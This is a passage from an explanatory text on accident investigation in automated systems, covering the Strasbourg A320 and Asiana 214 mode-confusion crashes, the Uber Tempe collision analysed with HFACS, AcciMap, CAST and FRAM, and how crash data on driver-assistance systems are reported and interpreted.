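The probable cause includes the officers' overreliance, the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act. An investigator therefore learns more by asking the four questions about each missed opportunity than by asking whether the design or the crew was at fault for the whole accident.

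### Strasbourg: one number with two meanings

On 20 January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountainside while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The approach procedure called for a 3.3-degree descent, or about 800 feet a minute, but the aircraft was descending at about 3,300.

On the A320, pilots set the descent with one knob and one small window that served two modes. In flight path angle mode, a descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3". In vertical speed mode, the window showed hundreds of feet a minute, so "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The two readings differed mainly by a decimal point and a small label. A pilot who meant to enter the angle but had the panel in vertical speed mode would descend about four times as fast as he intended.

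The French commission of inquiry into the accident near Mont Sainte-Odile did not establish that this mode error occurred, though retellings often present it as fact. In its final report (1993), the commission said it could not determine with certainty why the aircraft had descended so fast. It thought it fairly probable that the crew had confused the two modes or selected the wrong value, and very unlikely that the panel had malfunctioned.

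The panel and the main flight display both showed which mode was active. The pilots also had other cues, including the high descent rate, the low nose and the increasing speed, but they did not react to them before the impact. The commission attributed this partly to poor cross-checking and sparse communication between the pilots. It judged the displays adequate in normal conditions but found that they gave too little warning to a crew that had already misunderstood the situation. This crew probably never wondered which mode was active, so a decimal point indicating the mode was unlikely to help them.

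Both pilots were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on the type. Inexperience makes a lapse more likely, but every pilot is inexperienced on a new aircraft at first, so the designers should have expected users like these. The crew was also busy, because a late change of plan meant they had to correct their course, configure the aircraft and start the descent all at once.

Anyone could confirm on an A320 of that period that the two settings looked alike, so the weakness in the panel is real even if this crew made some other mistake. The claim that it caused this crash remains a hypothesis.

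### Asiana 214: engaged, but not controlling speed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 with 307 people on board struck the seawall short of a runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777, with an instructor beside him. The radio signal that normally guides the descent was out of service, so they were making a visual approach.

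According to the NTSB's report on the accident, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), the aircraft was too high, and the pilot tried to descend faster by selecting an autopilot mode called flight level change. The altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft, so the autopilot started a climb. The pilot disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

The autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed, had entered a mode called HOLD, in which it stays engaged but leaves the thrust levers where the pilot has put them. The engines stayed at idle while the speed fell through the target of 137 knots to about 103. The crew recognised the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until the aircraft was below 100 feet, which was too late.

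None of the three pilots in the cockpit, including an observer, noticed when the word HOLD appeared at the top of the main flight display. Reading it might not have helped, since a pilot could reasonably take "hold" to mean that the autothrottle was holding the speed. The trainee told investigators that he had expected the autothrottle to add power if the speed became too low. It would have in many situations, but HOLD disables that protection.

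The same behaviour had surprised a test pilot from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2010. During certification flights of the Boeing 787, whose autothrottle has a similar mode, he found that the autothrottle did not restore a falling speed. European regulators also raised the issue. Since the behaviour surprised a test pilot, a trainee's misunderstanding of it is weak evidence of incompetence.

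Boeing rejected the finding that the design had contributed to the accident, pointing out that its automatic flight system had made more than 55 million safe landings across several models. But that figure includes every landing on which the autothrottle was controlling speed as the pilots expected. To judge this weakness, an investigator would need to know how many crews had descended with the autothrottle in HOLD and the engines at idle, and how many of them had let the speed fall too far.

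The crew's failure to watch the airspeed needs a separate explanation. Pilots learn to watch it on every approach, whatever the autothrottle is doing, and a comparable crew might have misunderstood HOLD and still noticed a loss of 34 knots. The NTSB included both the unintended loss of automatic speed control and the inadequate monitoring in its probable cause. It listed as contributing factors fatigue and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had explained poorly.

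### Testing pilots' mode awareness in simulators

These accidents suggest that competent pilots can lose track of what the automation is doing, but accidents are a biased sample because nobody investigates the flights on which the crew understood every mode. Sarter and Woods therefore studied the question in simulators.

*Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994) describes an experiment in which 20 airline pilots flew a scenario built around situations that earlier surveys and training observations had found troublesome. The pilots carried out routine tasks with the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route, and handled less common events. The experimenters checked whether the pilots knew which modes were active and what the automation would do next.

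*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* argues that pilots' difficulties with automation are failures of coordination. Part of the experimental evidence came from pilots who could make the system work in standard situations. Many had gaps in their understanding that appeared in unusual situations, especially when time was short. For example, when they had to abandon a take-off at low speed with the autothrottle on, most did not disconnect it, so it could have pushed the thrust levers forward again.

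*Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent* (2000) reports a later study in which Sarter and Woods tested 18 pilots in a full A320 simulator. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred. Pilots also had more opportunities to fail by doing nothing on this more independent aircraft, because the automation could take an unwanted action without any new instruction from them.

Pilots may fail to look at the mode display, or they may look at it without understanding it, and neither experiment shows which. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a simulated flight of about an hour and found both problems. The pilots looked at basic flight information much more than at the mode display. They often failed to check the modes they had selected or to notice automatic changes, and sometimes they saw a mode but didn't work out how it would affect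 the aircraft. A brighter display might help pilots who don't look, but pilots who misunderstand HOLD need a different label or a simpler mode.

The experimenters chose events likely to cause difficulty, so their results do not show how often pilots make these errors on ordinary flights. They also did not recreate the Strasbourg or San Francisco approaches. But the results make it harder to dismiss those crews as exceptional, since working airline pilots made similar errors when no lives were at stake and they knew someone was watching.

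Pilots' own accounts of their training support this. An FAA human factors team reported in the 1990s that most pilots learned to handle the automation mainly on the job and took about a year of airline flying to become competent. David Learmount wrote in Flight International that the team also found considerable evidence that pilots often poorly understood exactly what the automation did.

### Similar weaknesses in other accidents

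The autothrottle problem at San Francisco had a precedent. Sheridan and Nadler describe an Airbus A300 that levelled off near the Florida coast in the 1990s while its crew believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed. The autothrottle had disengaged, and the aircraft slowed to almost 40 knots below the speed the crew had set, then stalled. The only signs of the disengagement were an indication that turned from green to amber and a button light that went out.

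The grounding of the Royal Majesty has been compared with the 1972 crash of a Lockheed L-1011 in the Florida Everglades. The whole crew was busy with a faulty landing gear light and did not notice that the autopilot was no longer holding the altitude. Many later autopilots gave an alert when they disconnected, and some kept sounding it until the pilot responded. The Royal Majesty's receiver, more than twenty years after the crash, gave only one second of chirps as a warning.

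Sheridan and Nadler counted 37 accidents, although their table lists 38 events, including a BMW dashboard with about 700 features and the remote controls of video recorders. They judged whether each event involved design, procedures, management or training, and found many examples of each. They concluded that most of the failures happened because people overlooked fairly simple things, and that no amount of training can make up for poor design.

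That conclusion fits the cases, but the cases were assembled in a way that favours it. Many came from books about badly designed technology, and the table reflects one author's judgement. The summaries also lose detail. The one for the Royal Majesty gives the probable cause as overreliance and poor training, but omits the design deficiencies that the NTSB included in the same statement. An investigator can use such a collection to find earlier cases, but should then read the original reports.

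In one of their cases, at a British chemical plant, the programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if a fault occurred. A warning of low oil in a gearbox arrived just after catalyst had entered a reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer followed its specification, sounding the alarm and keeping the flow low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, although no operator had made a mistake and no part was faulty.

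### What counts as an automation failure?

The chemical plant's computer followed its specification, so an engineer could say that it did not fail. Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson think this definition of failure is too narrow. Their paper *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, reviews three aviation events and proposes a broader classification. They wanted researchers to test people with the kinds of failure that occur in real work.

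| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | The automation loses a function because of faulty hardware, software or power | Ice removes an aircraft's reliable airspeed reading |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation works as intended but in conditions its designers did not plan for, or it conceals a fault elsewhere | The chemical plant's computer keeps the cooling water low |
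| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The operator cannot recognise a mode or a failure, or authority is badly divided between person and machine | HOLD mode on Asiana 214 |
| Human or organisational slip or misconception | Someone switches the automation off by accident, misunderstands it, or lacks training | The L-1011 crew loses altitude hold without noticing |

The groups overlap. Skraaning and Jamieson put Asiana 214 in two of them, as a hidden mode and as automation working outside its design conditions. The Royal Majesty could go in three, because a cable failed, the autopilot carried on without detecting the failure, and the console did not show the change of mode.

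In one of the fifteen commentaries the journal published, Mica Endsley, who studies situation awareness, objected that the classification mixes causes with effects. For example, switching off the automation by accident counts as a human slip, although a badly placed button may have caused it. She also argued that nobody had shown that the categories affect operators differently. In a set of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, she found mode errors or accidental disconnections in 38 per cent, but no clear difference in outcome between types of automation problem.

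Other commentators worried about the classification's boundaries. Chiou, in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), was concerned that people could use the classification's language to blame operators, even if that was not the intent. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, in *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024), pointed out that operators care about what the automation does for them, so any loss of that help is a failure from their point of view. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), argued that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface shows what the automation is doing, whether or not it has failed.

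Skraaning and Jamieson replied that many of their critics wanted a tool for a different purpose. They had built their classification to help researchers design experiments, and a classification does not have to explain causes. They argued that the term "automation failure" would become too vague to test if it covered every bad outcome. They accepted that they did not yet have evidence that their categories of failure affect people differently, and said they were studying systemic failures in nuclear control room simulators. They also revised the classification, adding some of the failures that commentators had suggested and rewording entries that seemed to blame operators.

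Their defence is reasonable for a researcher choosing an experiment, but Endsley's objection matters to an accident investigator. Classifying the L-1011 crash as a "slip" might discourage an investigator from asking why altitude hold was so easy to switch off and why the change was so hard to notice. The classification is more useful as a list of possibilities to check, particularly for someone inclined to stop looking once every component has passed its test.

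In another of the commentaries, Kanaan and Donmez classified 93 automation failures from studies of driving and found a gap in the research. They put 82 in the group that includes hidden or unexpected modes, but found only two studies of systemic failures, the group to which the chemical plant failure belongs.

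## Tracing causes beyond the operator

After finding a weakness in the equipment, an investigator still has to explain why a company built it that way and why nobody caught the problem before the accident. The people who can answer are usually engineers, managers and regulators who were not at the scene. Safety researchers have devised several methods for tracing how these people contributed to an accident, including HFACS, AcciMap, CAST and FRAM. The differences between the methods are easiest to see when they are applied to the same crash.

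### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software had been driving for about 19 minutes. It was meant to do all the driving on a mapped route, but because it was still in development, Uber relied on an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

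The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between staying still and moving along the left lane |
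| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Staying still |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. The NTSB also found that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. However, the agency wrote elsewhere in its report that the software could sometimes predict such a crossing, but only for someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian.

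By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, and limited how quickly deceleration could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. In such an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". Uber wanted to avoid violent braking for false alarms, and the pause gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over. But Uber did not program the software to alert the operator when the pause began. If a collision was still unavoidable after the pause, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking as hard as possible to soften the impact.

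The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The recorded speeds suggest that the car was about 73 feet from her when the pause began. If it had braked immediately, but increased the braking force only as fast as Uber allowed, it would have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph. Without that limit as well, the impact speed might have been about 20 mph. Removing the pause alone would therefore have made only a small difference, because the software had recognised the danger so late.

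A camera facing the operator showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Her final look, which began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds, covered nearly all the time the software had been tracking the woman. The operator told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet displaying the software's status. But the video showed her putting a phone at the bottom of the console before the drive, and phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. She had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes, according to its log.

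Less than five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while its competitor Cruise still used two (Fortune, 2019). Uber's testing unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. The NTSB found that Uber's managers could have checked the operators' behaviour on video but rarely did.

Uber had also set Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk across the road. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The true benefit may have been smaller, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car was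 travelling at about the highest speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians.

### HFACS: coding each failure

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann published HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, in 2001. It builds on James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. The analyst gives each failure in the investigation record a code from a fixed list, starting with the failures of the people at the scene and working up through the conditions they were in, their supervision and their organisation. The analyst can then combine the resulting table of codes with those from other accidents to look for patterns.

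Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, applied it to Tempe along with seven other methods.

| HFACS level | Failures in the Tempe collision |
|---|---|
| Organisational influences | Uber failed to identify risky behaviour in its testing programme |
| Supervision | Uber gave one operator too many tasks and did not plan for risky behaviour by operators |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | A paved area between the carriageways looked like a crossing; the signs were unlit; Volvo's safety system was off; the software misclassified the pedestrian; she was intoxicated; the operator had competing tasks |
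| Unsafe acts | The pedestrian did not use the crosswalk; the operator lost awareness of the road and allegedly watched a video |

The table shows at a glance that the operator's phone was one problem among many, but it is less useful for explaining those problems. It lists the switching off of Volvo's safety system under "technological environment", alongside the software's errors, although Uber and Volvo chose to switch it off. The codes also do not show how one failure led to another. The four standard levels stop at the company, so the table omits Arizona's lack of oversight, although some analysts have added a level for government.

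### AcciMap: linking decisions across levels

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced AcciMap, a method for tracing the causes of an accident, in 1997. The analyst first lists everyone who could have influenced the accident, from government down to the people and equipment on the road. For each of them, the analyst asks what they did or failed to do, writes each answer in a box at the right level, and draws arrows from each box to the ones it affected. The analyst can then use the resulting one-page diagram to propose changes at each level.

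Stanton and colleagues identified 19 such actors and 39 decisions, actions and events in the Tempe crash, and made 21 recommendations. One path through the diagram starts with California, which revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because Uber would not apply for a permit. Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test in his state, which had no safety rules for such testing. Uber was therefore free to put one person in the car for an eight-hour shift of repetitive monitoring, and that person looked at her phone.

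Each arrow is a claim that needs its own evidence. The NTSB confirmed that Arizona had no process for checking applications to test, so that part of the path is plausible. It is less clear whether a permit would have kept the second operator in the car, since Arizona's officials might have approved Uber's plan as it stood. An analyst can test an arrow by asking whether the later event would probably have happened without the earlier one. If nobody can tell, a dotted line would show that the link is uncertain.

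AcciMap also records decisions better than the reasons for them. The diagram can show that Uber removed the second operator, but the analyst has to find out separately what the managers thought that person contributed. The NTSB reports that the tablet had simplified the monitoring task, which may have made one person seem enough. But removing the second person still left the remaining operator with more to do and nobody to notice when she looked away.

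### CAST: following the control loops

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) comes from STAMP, an accident model that Nancy Leveson published in 2004. In STAMP, an accident is a failure to enforce the limits that keep a system safe. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, acts on something and needs feedback to know whether the action worked. The analyst's steps are roughly these:

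1. Define the accident and the safety limit that should have prevented it. In Tempe, a test car must not hit anyone even if the software misjudges what it detects.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls whom and what information comes back.
3. For each controller, find the actions that were missing, wrong or late, the feedback that was missing, and the picture of the situation on which the controller acted.
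4. Look for poor coordination between controllers and for controls that weakened over time.
5. Propose changes to the controls and the feedback.

The analysis produces a diagram of the control structure and an explanation of why each important control was inadequate. Its third step applies the principle of local rationality to managers and regulators as well as the operator.

In one loop at Tempe, Uber's managers were the controllers, and they needed to control the operator's attention. They tried to do this through three weeks of training and through written procedures that required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. Video of her face could have provided feedback, but managers rarely watched such footage. They knew that she had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had never received a reprimand. They had also given her a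 performance award for late 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. None of this showed whether she watched the road, so the managers could go on believing that she did even when she didn't.

A much faster loop ran inside the car. The software used sensor data to control the brakes, and its emergency procedure relied on the operator to intervene. It had no information about where she was looking, and it gave her no signal that it had reached the limit of what it could handle until a fifth of a second before impact. Each was supposed to make up for the other's failures, but Uber had given neither the feedback to do so. The same kind of diagram could describe someone supervising an AI agent.

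In the outermost loop, Arizona could have controlled Uber's testing by approving or refusing applications, and officials would have learned from them how Uber planned to deal with inattentive operators. Arizona didn't require applications, so it lacked both this control and this information.

Stanton and colleagues concluded from their own CAST analysis that the problems were mainly with control and less with feedback. The NTSB later found that Uber had a procedure but its managers rarely checked whether it was working, which makes that conclusion hard to accept. Stanton and colleagues had only the preliminary report and news coverage, so they may not have known this.

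CAST takes time and requires the analyst to know a lot about the organisations involved. It also assumes that one party controls another, which describes a company and its employee better than two companies that negotiated over a car, as Volvo and Uber did. Volvo had allowed Uber to switch off the car's safety system but did not supervise Uber.

### FRAM: combining ordinary variations

Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts with how a job normally succeeds. The analyst lists the functions the job requires, such as "detect objects" and "monitor the road", and notes what each one needs, what it produces, and how much its timing and quality vary from day to day. The analyst then connects the functions and looks for variations that are harmless separately but dangerous together. The output is a network diagram, with suggestions for monitoring or reducing those variations.

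This approach fits a detail of the Tempe collision. On her first lap of the route, about 23 minutes before the crash, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and nothing happened. Her last look down before the crash was less than a fifth as long. The software, too, may often have reclassified objects without consequence, because most objects are not about to enter the car's path. On the second lap, a long look down coincided with a series of reclassifications and a person in the road.

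The FRAM analysis by Stanton and colleagues was less revealing. They found that 7 of 13 functions had not behaved as safe operation required, including the pedestrian's reading of the sign and the operator's monitoring. That is close to a list of failures, which the other methods also provide. Using FRAM properly would require data from uneventful drives to show how much each function usually varied. Uber's cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times, so Uber could presumably have supplied such data. Even then, an analyst could not assume that "normal variation" was acceptable, because common behaviour can break a rule.

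### What the comparison found

Stanton and colleagues compared these four methods with four others: fault trees, Bow-Tie diagrams of causes and consequences, a timeline method called STEP, and EAST-BL, which maps networks of tasks, people and information. They judged the methods on four sets of criteria.

| Criteria | What they found |
|---|---|
| Coverage of six levels, from equipment to government | Only AcciMap and CAST covered all six |
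| Agreement with Rasmussen's seven principles of how accidents happen | AcciMap met six, most of the others five, Bow-Tie four and FRAM three |
| Methodological quality, including reliability and validity | AcciMap and fault trees did best |
| Practicality, including ease of use and time needed | AcciMap did best |

Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap for a proposed body to investigate road crashes in Britain. But they did the ratings themselves, and the RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019), a report on the same comparison, describes the process as expert judgement. Two of the four tests also favoured AcciMap because they used levels and principles devised by Rasmussen, who also devised AcciMap. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that its good result on the principles was perhaps no surprise. In their favour, Stanton recommended AcciMap even though he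 had helped to create a competing method, EAST-BL. Their ratings are a reasonable guide to what each method covers, but a poor way to judge which one finds the true causes more often.

None of the methods could correct errors in the researchers' source information. Several of the analyses treat the road as unlit, and the recommendations include better lighting. The NTSB later reported that police had found five of the six nearby street lights working, and its investigators thought visibility was considerably better than the widely seen video suggested. Stanton and colleagues also wrote that Uber's software had called for emergency braking, which engineers had disabled. According to the final report, however, Volvo's braking was switched off, and Uber's software followed a rule against braking hard when doing so could not prevent the collision.

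### Would another analyst reach the same result?

To find out whether analysts classify failures consistently, researchers would give several of them the same file, have them work separately and measure how often they agreed, after allowing for chance. The allowance matters because two analysts who each labelled 80 per cent of failures "unsafe acts" at random would still agree 68 per cent of the time about whether to use that label.

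Stanton and colleagues found little or no information about the reliability and validity of most of the eight methods, although they considered these perhaps the most important qualities for a method to have. They expect the fixed codes in HFACS to make analysts more consistent. CAST has a standard list of control flaws, but the analyst still has to decide which controllers to include. AcciMap has no standard categories, though researchers have developed some for lorry crashes and outdoor activities, and FRAM leaves the choice of functions largely to the analyst. These features are reasons to expect more or less agreement among analysts, but they don't measure it.

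Analysts could disagree even about the HFACS table for Tempe. It lists Uber's failure to identify risky behaviour under both organisation and supervision, and another analyst might reasonably count it once. It classes the operator's phone use as a "routine violation", meaning habitual rule-breaking, but the evidence covers only one evening. An analyst who called it an exceptional violation would probably look less closely at what Uber tolerated.

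Analysts can differ before they choose a method. Tempe police calculated that the operator's eyes were off the road for a little over 25 per cent of the time, while the NTSB found that she was looking down for 34 per cent. The two may have measured different parts of the drive or used different definitions. It would therefore be sensible for two people to code or map a serious accident independently and discuss their differences before publishing.

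### When a simpler method is enough

Stanton and colleagues accept that Britain could not afford an AcciMap for each of its roughly 1,700 road deaths a year. They would reserve it for crashes that kill several people and for types of crash that recur.

A timeline is often enough to establish what happened, and a fault tree may be enough to show which combination of failures was necessary. The analyst puts the accident at the top and works down through its immediate causes, marking whether each event required all of the causes below it or just one. In the Tempe tree, the collision required all three of its immediate causes: the pedestrian crossed where she did, the emergency braking did not act, and the operator intervened too late. The tree quickly shows where a single change could have prevented the collision, but not why Uber had failed to make that change.

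A short list of questions may be better still for screening many incidents. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists five that Barnhart and colleagues proposed in 1975: did the pilot get the necessary information, judge its quality, understand the aircraft's true state, choose the safest action and carry it out? The Tempe operator's difficulty began with getting the necessary information, since she was looking down and the car gave her no useful warning.

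A simple method is enough when one organisation can fix the weakness and the likely fix is the same whatever the cause. If a warning light is mislabelled, the manufacturer can correct the label without anyone mapping the regulator's decisions. A larger analysis is worthwhile when the problem returns after a repair, or when several organisations each assumed another was dealing with it.

### Where to stop

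Every cause has its own causes. An analyst could continue from Uber's managers to the competition between self-driving companies, and from there to the investors who funded it. Analysts usually stop for practical reasons, either because the evidence runs out or because nobody at the next level could act on the finding.

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Tempe crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. Like the statements for the two Ford crashes, this one begins with the person in the driver's seat. It then lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to counter their complacency as contributing factors, all of which the Board attributed to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were the impaired pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

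There is a good argument for putting distraction first, since the Board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. But changing another factor might also have prevented the accident, so this finding does not make distraction the most important one. The Board's six recommendations went to NHTSA, Arizona, the association of state vehicle administrators and Uber, and none concerned what individual operators should do. Someone who read only the opening of the probable cause would be misled about what the investigation concluded.

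A crash five days later led to an argument over the same issue. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot hit a damaged crash attenuator, a barrier meant to cushion impacts, in Mountain View, California. The driver, who had been using a game on his phone, died. The Board's February 2020 report included his distraction in the probable cause. *Understanding misuse of partially automated vehicles* (Smyth, Ulahannan and colleagues, 2021), a critique for the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), a British professional body, questioned that description.

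They argued that "distraction" usually means a brief diversion from a person's main task. This driver's hands had been off the wheel for about a third of the time since he switched Autopilot on. He seemed to have turned his attention away voluntarily, perhaps for long periods, and driving may no longer have been his main task. They preferred "inattention", which they thought would lead investigators to ask why he had stopped paying attention.

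The argument about definitions is weak, because the CIEHF critique itself quotes NHTSA's definition of distraction as a diversion of attention from activities critical for safe driving "to a competing activity". Playing a phone game fits that definition, however long the game lasts. Calling the behaviour "inattention", like calling it "complacency", only renames it, so an investigator still has to find out what made looking away seem safe.

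The Board had already done much of this. Its probable cause statement began with Autopilot steering the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and cited both the driver's distraction and his overreliance on Autopilot. It named Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver's engagement as a contributing factor. The Board also found that the timing of the car's alerts was insufficient to make him respond. Smyth and colleagues agreed with the Board about the monitoring and the alerts, and wanted it to give these findings more weight. They also argued that a car without proven driver monitoring should not offer partial automation at all.

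The Board had ruled out the driver's familiarity with the car as a factor, apparently because he knew how to operate it. Smyth and colleagues had a stronger case when they replied that familiarity could have been the problem. The driver used Autopilot on a regular route and knew that it had previously had trouble at this place, but it had never crashed, so his trust may have grown with use, as the Williston driver's may have. Smyth and colleagues also thought drivers might need mandatory training before using such systems.

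In the Tempe crash, the NTSB similarly ruled out the operator's experience and her knowledge of the automation as factors, but it also found that her long distraction was typical of automation complacency. If complacency comes from seeing automation work reliably, her 73 trips around the route are part of the explanation. The Board seems to have treated experience as a measure of skill, so that only too little of it could contribute to a crash. Investigators could test whether more experience can also contribute by comparing how often new and long-standing operators look away on the same road, using video like the footage Uber already had.

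## Judging how far one case generalises

Uber's stored video could also have shown whether the Tempe operator looked down more than other operators on the same route, but the NTSB gave no figure for them. If most of them looked down for about a third of the drive, as she did, the job itself would be more likely to be the problem, whereas her own conduct would matter more if most did so for 5 per cent of it.

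An investigator who finds ten crashes like the first has good evidence that the failure path recurs, but still doesn't know how often the system fails. Calculating a rate also requires a measure of use, which researchers call exposure, such as the miles people drove with the automation on. Outsiders often don't know those miles. Successful rescues also go unrecorded, because a driver who looks up in time and brakes has nothing to report, so ten crashes could be ten failures out of twelve close calls or out of ten thousand.

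Even a large set of crashes is easy to misread without exposure data. Ding, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation*, examined 1,001 crashes of cars with Level 2 systems and found that 67 per cent happened on highways. Drivers may use the systems most on highways, so this figure does not show that highways are the most dangerous place to use them. The data do suit the researchers' aim, which was to find what makes injuries worse once a crash has happened.

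Occasionally, investigators know how often a feature was used, which lets them estimate an incident rate. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which brings a parked car to its owner. According to Electrek, the agency identified 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, among "millions" of sessions. Even if there were only two million sessions, that would be about one reported incident per 12,600 sessions. The true rate could be higher, since owners may not report a scraped bumper.

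### Comparing crashes with ordinary driving

Epidemiologists often have to study a disease without knowing how common it is in the population. In a case-control study, they compare people who have the disease with people who do not, looking, for example, at how many in each group smoked. A case-control study of crashes would compare crashes that happened while the automation was on with randomly chosen moments of uneventful driving using the same system, on similar roads and at similar times of day.

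All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | Driver distracted | Driver attentive | Share distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 crashes | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 1,000 moments of ordinary driving | 300 | 700 | 30% |

Among the crashes, the odds of distraction are 120 to 80, or 1.5. In ordinary driving they are 300 to 700, or about 0.43. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.5, so in this example crashes are about 3.5 times as frequent per minute of distracted driving as per minute of attentive driving.

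Now suppose that drivers are distracted in 600 of the 1,000 ordinary moments. The odds ratio falls to 1. Distraction still appears in most of the crashes, but no more often than in ordinary driving, so it no longer helps to explain them.

To calculate a crash rate, the researcher needs to know the mileage as well as the odds ratio. If the 200 crashes happened over 100 million miles at similar speeds, the average is 2 crashes per million miles, with 4 per million for distracted drivers and about 1.1 for attentive ones.

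The comparison also depends on measuring distraction the same way in both groups. After a fatal crash, investigators subpoena phone records and study the driver's gaze frame by frame. If researchers examined ordinary driving less closely, they would miss some distraction there and overestimate how dangerous distraction is. Because everyone in this example is using the automation, researchers cannot tell from the result whether the automation made people more distracted. For that, they would need to observe comparable drivers steering by hand.

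### What carmakers must report

In the United States, much of the public information about Level 2 crashes comes from an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The version now in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. A carmaker must report a crash on a public road within five days of learning of it if the Level 2 system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and the crash had at least one of these results:

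- someone died
- someone went to hospital for treatment
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user

The 30-second window matters because automation often switches off just before impact. Fortune (2022) reported that in the crashes NHTSA was then examining, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact on average. A rule that counted only systems still running at impact could have missed many of those crashes.

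Before June 2025, carmakers had to report a Level 2 crash if a vehicle needed towing, even if the crash met no other reporting criterion. The towing criterion now applies only to cars with higher levels of automation, although the NTSB still listed it for Level 2 in March 2026. The number of reported Level 2 crashes could therefore fall after the change even if the roads were no safer.

A carmaker must report a crash once it receives notice of it, for example from a customer, a lawsuit or a news story, even if it has not verified the account. It cannot report crashes it never hears about. NHTSA's web page about the order, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns readers not to treat the reports as statistically representative and explains that companies do not have to submit how many cars they have made or how far those cars have travelled. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to collect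 the miles people drive with these systems on, and in 2020 it classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable.

### How Ford learned of its crashes

Ford reported 35 Level 2 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025. The NTSB used NHTSA's database to find out how the company had learned of each one.

| How Ford learned of the crash | July 2021 to May 2024 | June 2024 to December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
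| The driver or a representative | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| An owner's complaint to NHTSA | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Telematics | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| An NTSB inquiry | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ford's search of social media | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Another developer of automated driving | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ford's own test operation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Total | 17 | 18 | 35 |

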